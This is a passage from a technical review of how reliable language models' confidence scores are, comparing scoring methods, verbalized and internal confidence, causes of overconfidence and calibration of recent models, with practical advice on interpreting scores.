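A flip involves two answers to one question, whereas an AUROC calculated over a whole dataset mostly compares answers to different questions. A scorer that gave every answer to a question the same score could have a good overall AUROC if it scored easy questions higher than hard ones, but its AUROC within any single question would be 0.5. A good overall AUROC therefore doesn't show that a score will fall when the answer to a particular question goes from right to wrong.

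### Results for ten scoring methods

The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four datasets, averaged over models.

| Method | What the score uses | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.68–0.84 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Boosted probability | Probabilities of the dominant tokens | 0.71–0.86 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.01–0.07 |
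| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood, rescaled to match accuracy | 0.68–0.84 | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.05 |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.70–0.80 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Attention score | Statistics of the attention heads | 0.55–0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Hidden score | Statistics of the hidden states | 0.52–0.61 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.04 |
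| SAPLMA | Probe at the answer's last token | 0.67–0.88 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |
| P(IK) | Probe at the question's last token | 0.64–0.82 | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Verbalized confidence | A number the model states | 0.60–0.66 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Calib1 | A second model that reads the question and answer | 0.60–0.78 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.06–0.07 |

Most methods are robust and stable, but seven of the ten never exceed a sensitivity of 0.08. P(IK) is an actual method that works much like the simulated scorer. It reads the hidden state before the model answers, so it can't distinguish one answer from another, yet its AUROC reaches 0.82 on PopQA. The three most sensitive methods all use information from the answer. One of them, SAPLMA, has the lowest stability because a small change at the end of an answer can alter the hidden state it reads. For the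 lens question, it gave "Concave" a score of 1.00 and "Concave lens" 0.07.

Low sensitivity doesn't always mean the information is missing. Platt scaling rescales and shifts the sequence likelihood without changing the order of the scores, which is why the two methods have the same AUROC on every dataset. But it moves the scores closer together, so sensitivity drops from 0.16–0.20 to 0.03–0.05. Software that ranks answers would be unaffected, but a person reading 0.71 and 0.68 would probably treat them as the same.

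The results closest to a flip come from pairs of answers where one is right and the other wrong. P(True) has a sensitivity of 0.35 on these pairs, compared with 0.23 on pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. Verbalized confidence is almost equally sensitive to the two kinds of pair, at 0.09 and 0.08.

Larger models did only slightly better on the three properties. GPT-4o followed the same pattern, although the researchers could run only five of the methods on it. Its sensitivity was 0.11 for verbalized confidence and 0.23 for P(True).

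### The missing test

Neither robustness nor sensitivity measures how a confidence score changes when the answer changes. The robustness measure keeps only the prompts whose answers match the answer to the default prompt. These make up 64% of prompts on PopQA and 88% on TriviaQA, counting the default prompt, which always matches itself. Among the other prompts, about 40% on PopQA and 14% on TriviaQA changed the answer. These are the relevant cases here, although many probably went from one wrong answer to another.

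The sensitivity measure compares different answers sampled at random from a single prompt. Answers that are rare among these samples tend to have low sequence likelihood. After a flip, however, the new answer is the model's top answer under the new wording and may be as likely as the old answer was. Scores based on token probabilities could therefore differ less at flips than you would expect from the sensitivity figures.

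The existing runs should contain nearly all the data needed for a direct test. Researchers could take the discarded prompts that turned a correct answer into a wrong one and apply the paired comparison suggested above for the 2024 data. Xia and colleagues reworded only the instructions, so researchers would also have to reword the questions to test paraphrases.

### Verbalized and internal confidence

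Many commercial chatbots don't give users token probabilities, so users have to rely on verbalized confidence, the confidence a model states in its answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized confidence with internal confidence, the probability a model gives its chosen option, in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. On eight classification tasks, including natural language inference, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

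The average correlation between internal and verbalized confidence across individual questions was 0.135, so one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation is low partly because the scores bunch together. If a model's internal confidence is always between 0.97 and 0.99 and it always states 9 or 10, the correlation can be close to zero even though both measures are high. Zhang and colleagues call verbalized confidence a "lossy channel" because many levels of internal confidence can produce the same stated number. If internal confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.82 when the answer flipped and the model stated 9 both times, the user would see no drop.

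Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation than base models (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be due to chance), but their stated scores also had a higher calibration error (0.287 against 0.191). Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt raised verbalized confidence but weakened its relation to internal confidence. Xia and colleagues also found that rewording the request for a score reduced the robustness of verbalized confidence to 0.913, compared with 0.986 when they reworded only the instructions for answering.

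Verbalized confidence still contains some information that internal confidence does not. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with the option to decline. Internal and verbalized confidence from the first round each helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after accounting for the other. Verbalized confidence was worse than internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Hidden states just before the answer contained more information than either measure.

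The likelihood of a model's answers and its verbalized confidence can move in opposite directions. In one condition of a conversational test in *Not One Belief* (2026), the likelihood of Qwen2.5-7B's answers usually rose while its verbalized confidence stayed the same or fell. The drop in verbalized confidence didn't appear consistently in other model families, so it may be specific to that model.

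*Geometric Parrots* (2026) comes closer to testing verbalized confidence when answers change. Vision-language models answered questions and were then repeatedly told a different answer. Many answers changed, but no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition. Because that average includes the answers that stayed the same, it could hide a larger drop. If a fifth of the answers changed, confidence in those could have fallen by about 0.4 without moving the average by more than 0.079. Repeated assertions also give a model a reason to reconsider, which a paraphrase doesn't.

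### What inflates verbalized confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence in wrong answers. They studied two instruction-tuned, three-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. To measure how strongly each model preferred high ratings, they took the average logit of selected ratings from 70 to 99 and subtracted the average for ratings from 0 to 30.

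Next, they replaced the model's wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one, leaving everything else the same. They focused on cases where this sharply reduced the preference for high ratings, meaning the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one. They traced the effect mainly to a small set of components in the middle and late layers, many of which recurred across datasets. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference.

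A further test on Qwen shows that the effect has little to do with truth. In one example, the model had said that Henry Feilden was an architect, and the researchers tried four replacements:

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average change in the preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 logits |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 logits |
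| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 logits |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 logits |

In the cases that Zhao and colleagues selected, the correct answer lowered the model's confidence about as much as an unrelated phrase did. They conclude from these cases that the model is confident "in what it said, not in what is true". In other cases, the correct answer raised confidence, and they found that different components were responsible.

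When a paraphrase changes a model's answer from right to wrong, the model produces the wrong answer itself. If its confidence depends mainly on having given an answer, its verbalized confidence could be as high for the wrong answer as it was for the right one. This would fit the earlier finding that models assign more confidence to their own wrong answers than to wrong answers from the user. Nobody has yet tested this with paraphrases that change the model's answer.

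Zhao and colleagues reduced the inflation by subtracting a fixed direction from the activity of ten of these components. On PopQA, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. The gains on MMLU were smaller. Calibration error also falls if an overconfident model lowers all its scores by a similar amount, so these results don't show that the adjusted scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, which needs labelled examples, did at least as well in most comparisons.

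### Overconfidence in recent frontier models

Recent models can be well calibrated on one task and badly overconfident on another. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found overconfidence when they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate of its chance of resolving each one was 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%.

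The model's estimates were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. It resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of resolving, and 5 of the other 70. Selection probably explains part of the overconfidence, because a group of problems chosen for high estimates tends to include those where the model overestimated its chances. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they don't show how confident it would be in an answer it had already given.

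*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports models' stated confidence and accuracy on a short quiz about charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89% but answering correctly 97% of the time. Each model gave only 102 answers, and Gemini did worse on one-step questions (68%) than on two-step ones (93%), which suggests that something other than difficulty affected its results.

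*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares models by Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and stating 50% every time would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on how much reasoning it used. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation, so a newer model doesn't necessarily give more trustworthy confidence scores.

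### What a user can infer from a score

A high confidence score may be only weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and states at least 90% confidence in 95% of its correct answers and 80% of its errors. That gives 855 correct answers and 80 errors with high scores, so a high-scoring answer has a 91% chance of being right, compared with 90% for any answer. Some high-scoring errors, such as those Simhi and colleagues collected, are also near-certain by internal measures.

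Low scores are more informative in this example. Of the 65 answers with lower scores, 20 (31%) are wrong, compared with 10% of answers overall. Most are still right, so a low score is a reason to check the answer rather than reject it. When token probabilities are available, high entropy is also a warning that rewording might change the answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend flagging answers that combine high verbalized confidence with low internal confidence.

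Before relying on a confidence score, a practitioner should test it on questions with known answers from the same task, and keep the wording of the confidence request fixed. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), rewording that request moved the scores of between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. If nearly all the test scores are 9 or 10 out of 10, no threshold will separate correct answers from incorrect ones well.

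If different wordings really ask the same question and it has only one correct answer, conflicting answers prove that at least one is wrong, which no confidence score can prove. They don't show which one, and choosing the answer with the higher verbalized confidence is risky. In Xia and colleagues' data, that score differed by only about 0.09 between right and wrong answers, and was sometimes higher for the wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* found that rewording the request for a score changed the score by 0.05 to 0.08 on average.

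Combining many answers may work better. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by the model's stated confidence was right 78.3% of the time. The weighting may not account for all of the difference, because the researchers asked for confidence scores only in the weighted condition, and this may have changed the model's answers. The samples also came from a single wording of each question, so the result may not apply to votes across paraphrases.

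Agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* generated three more answers to each question and found that all three supported the original wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Rewording the questions might have exposed some of these errors, but a model that has learned a false fact will probably repeat it under most wordings.
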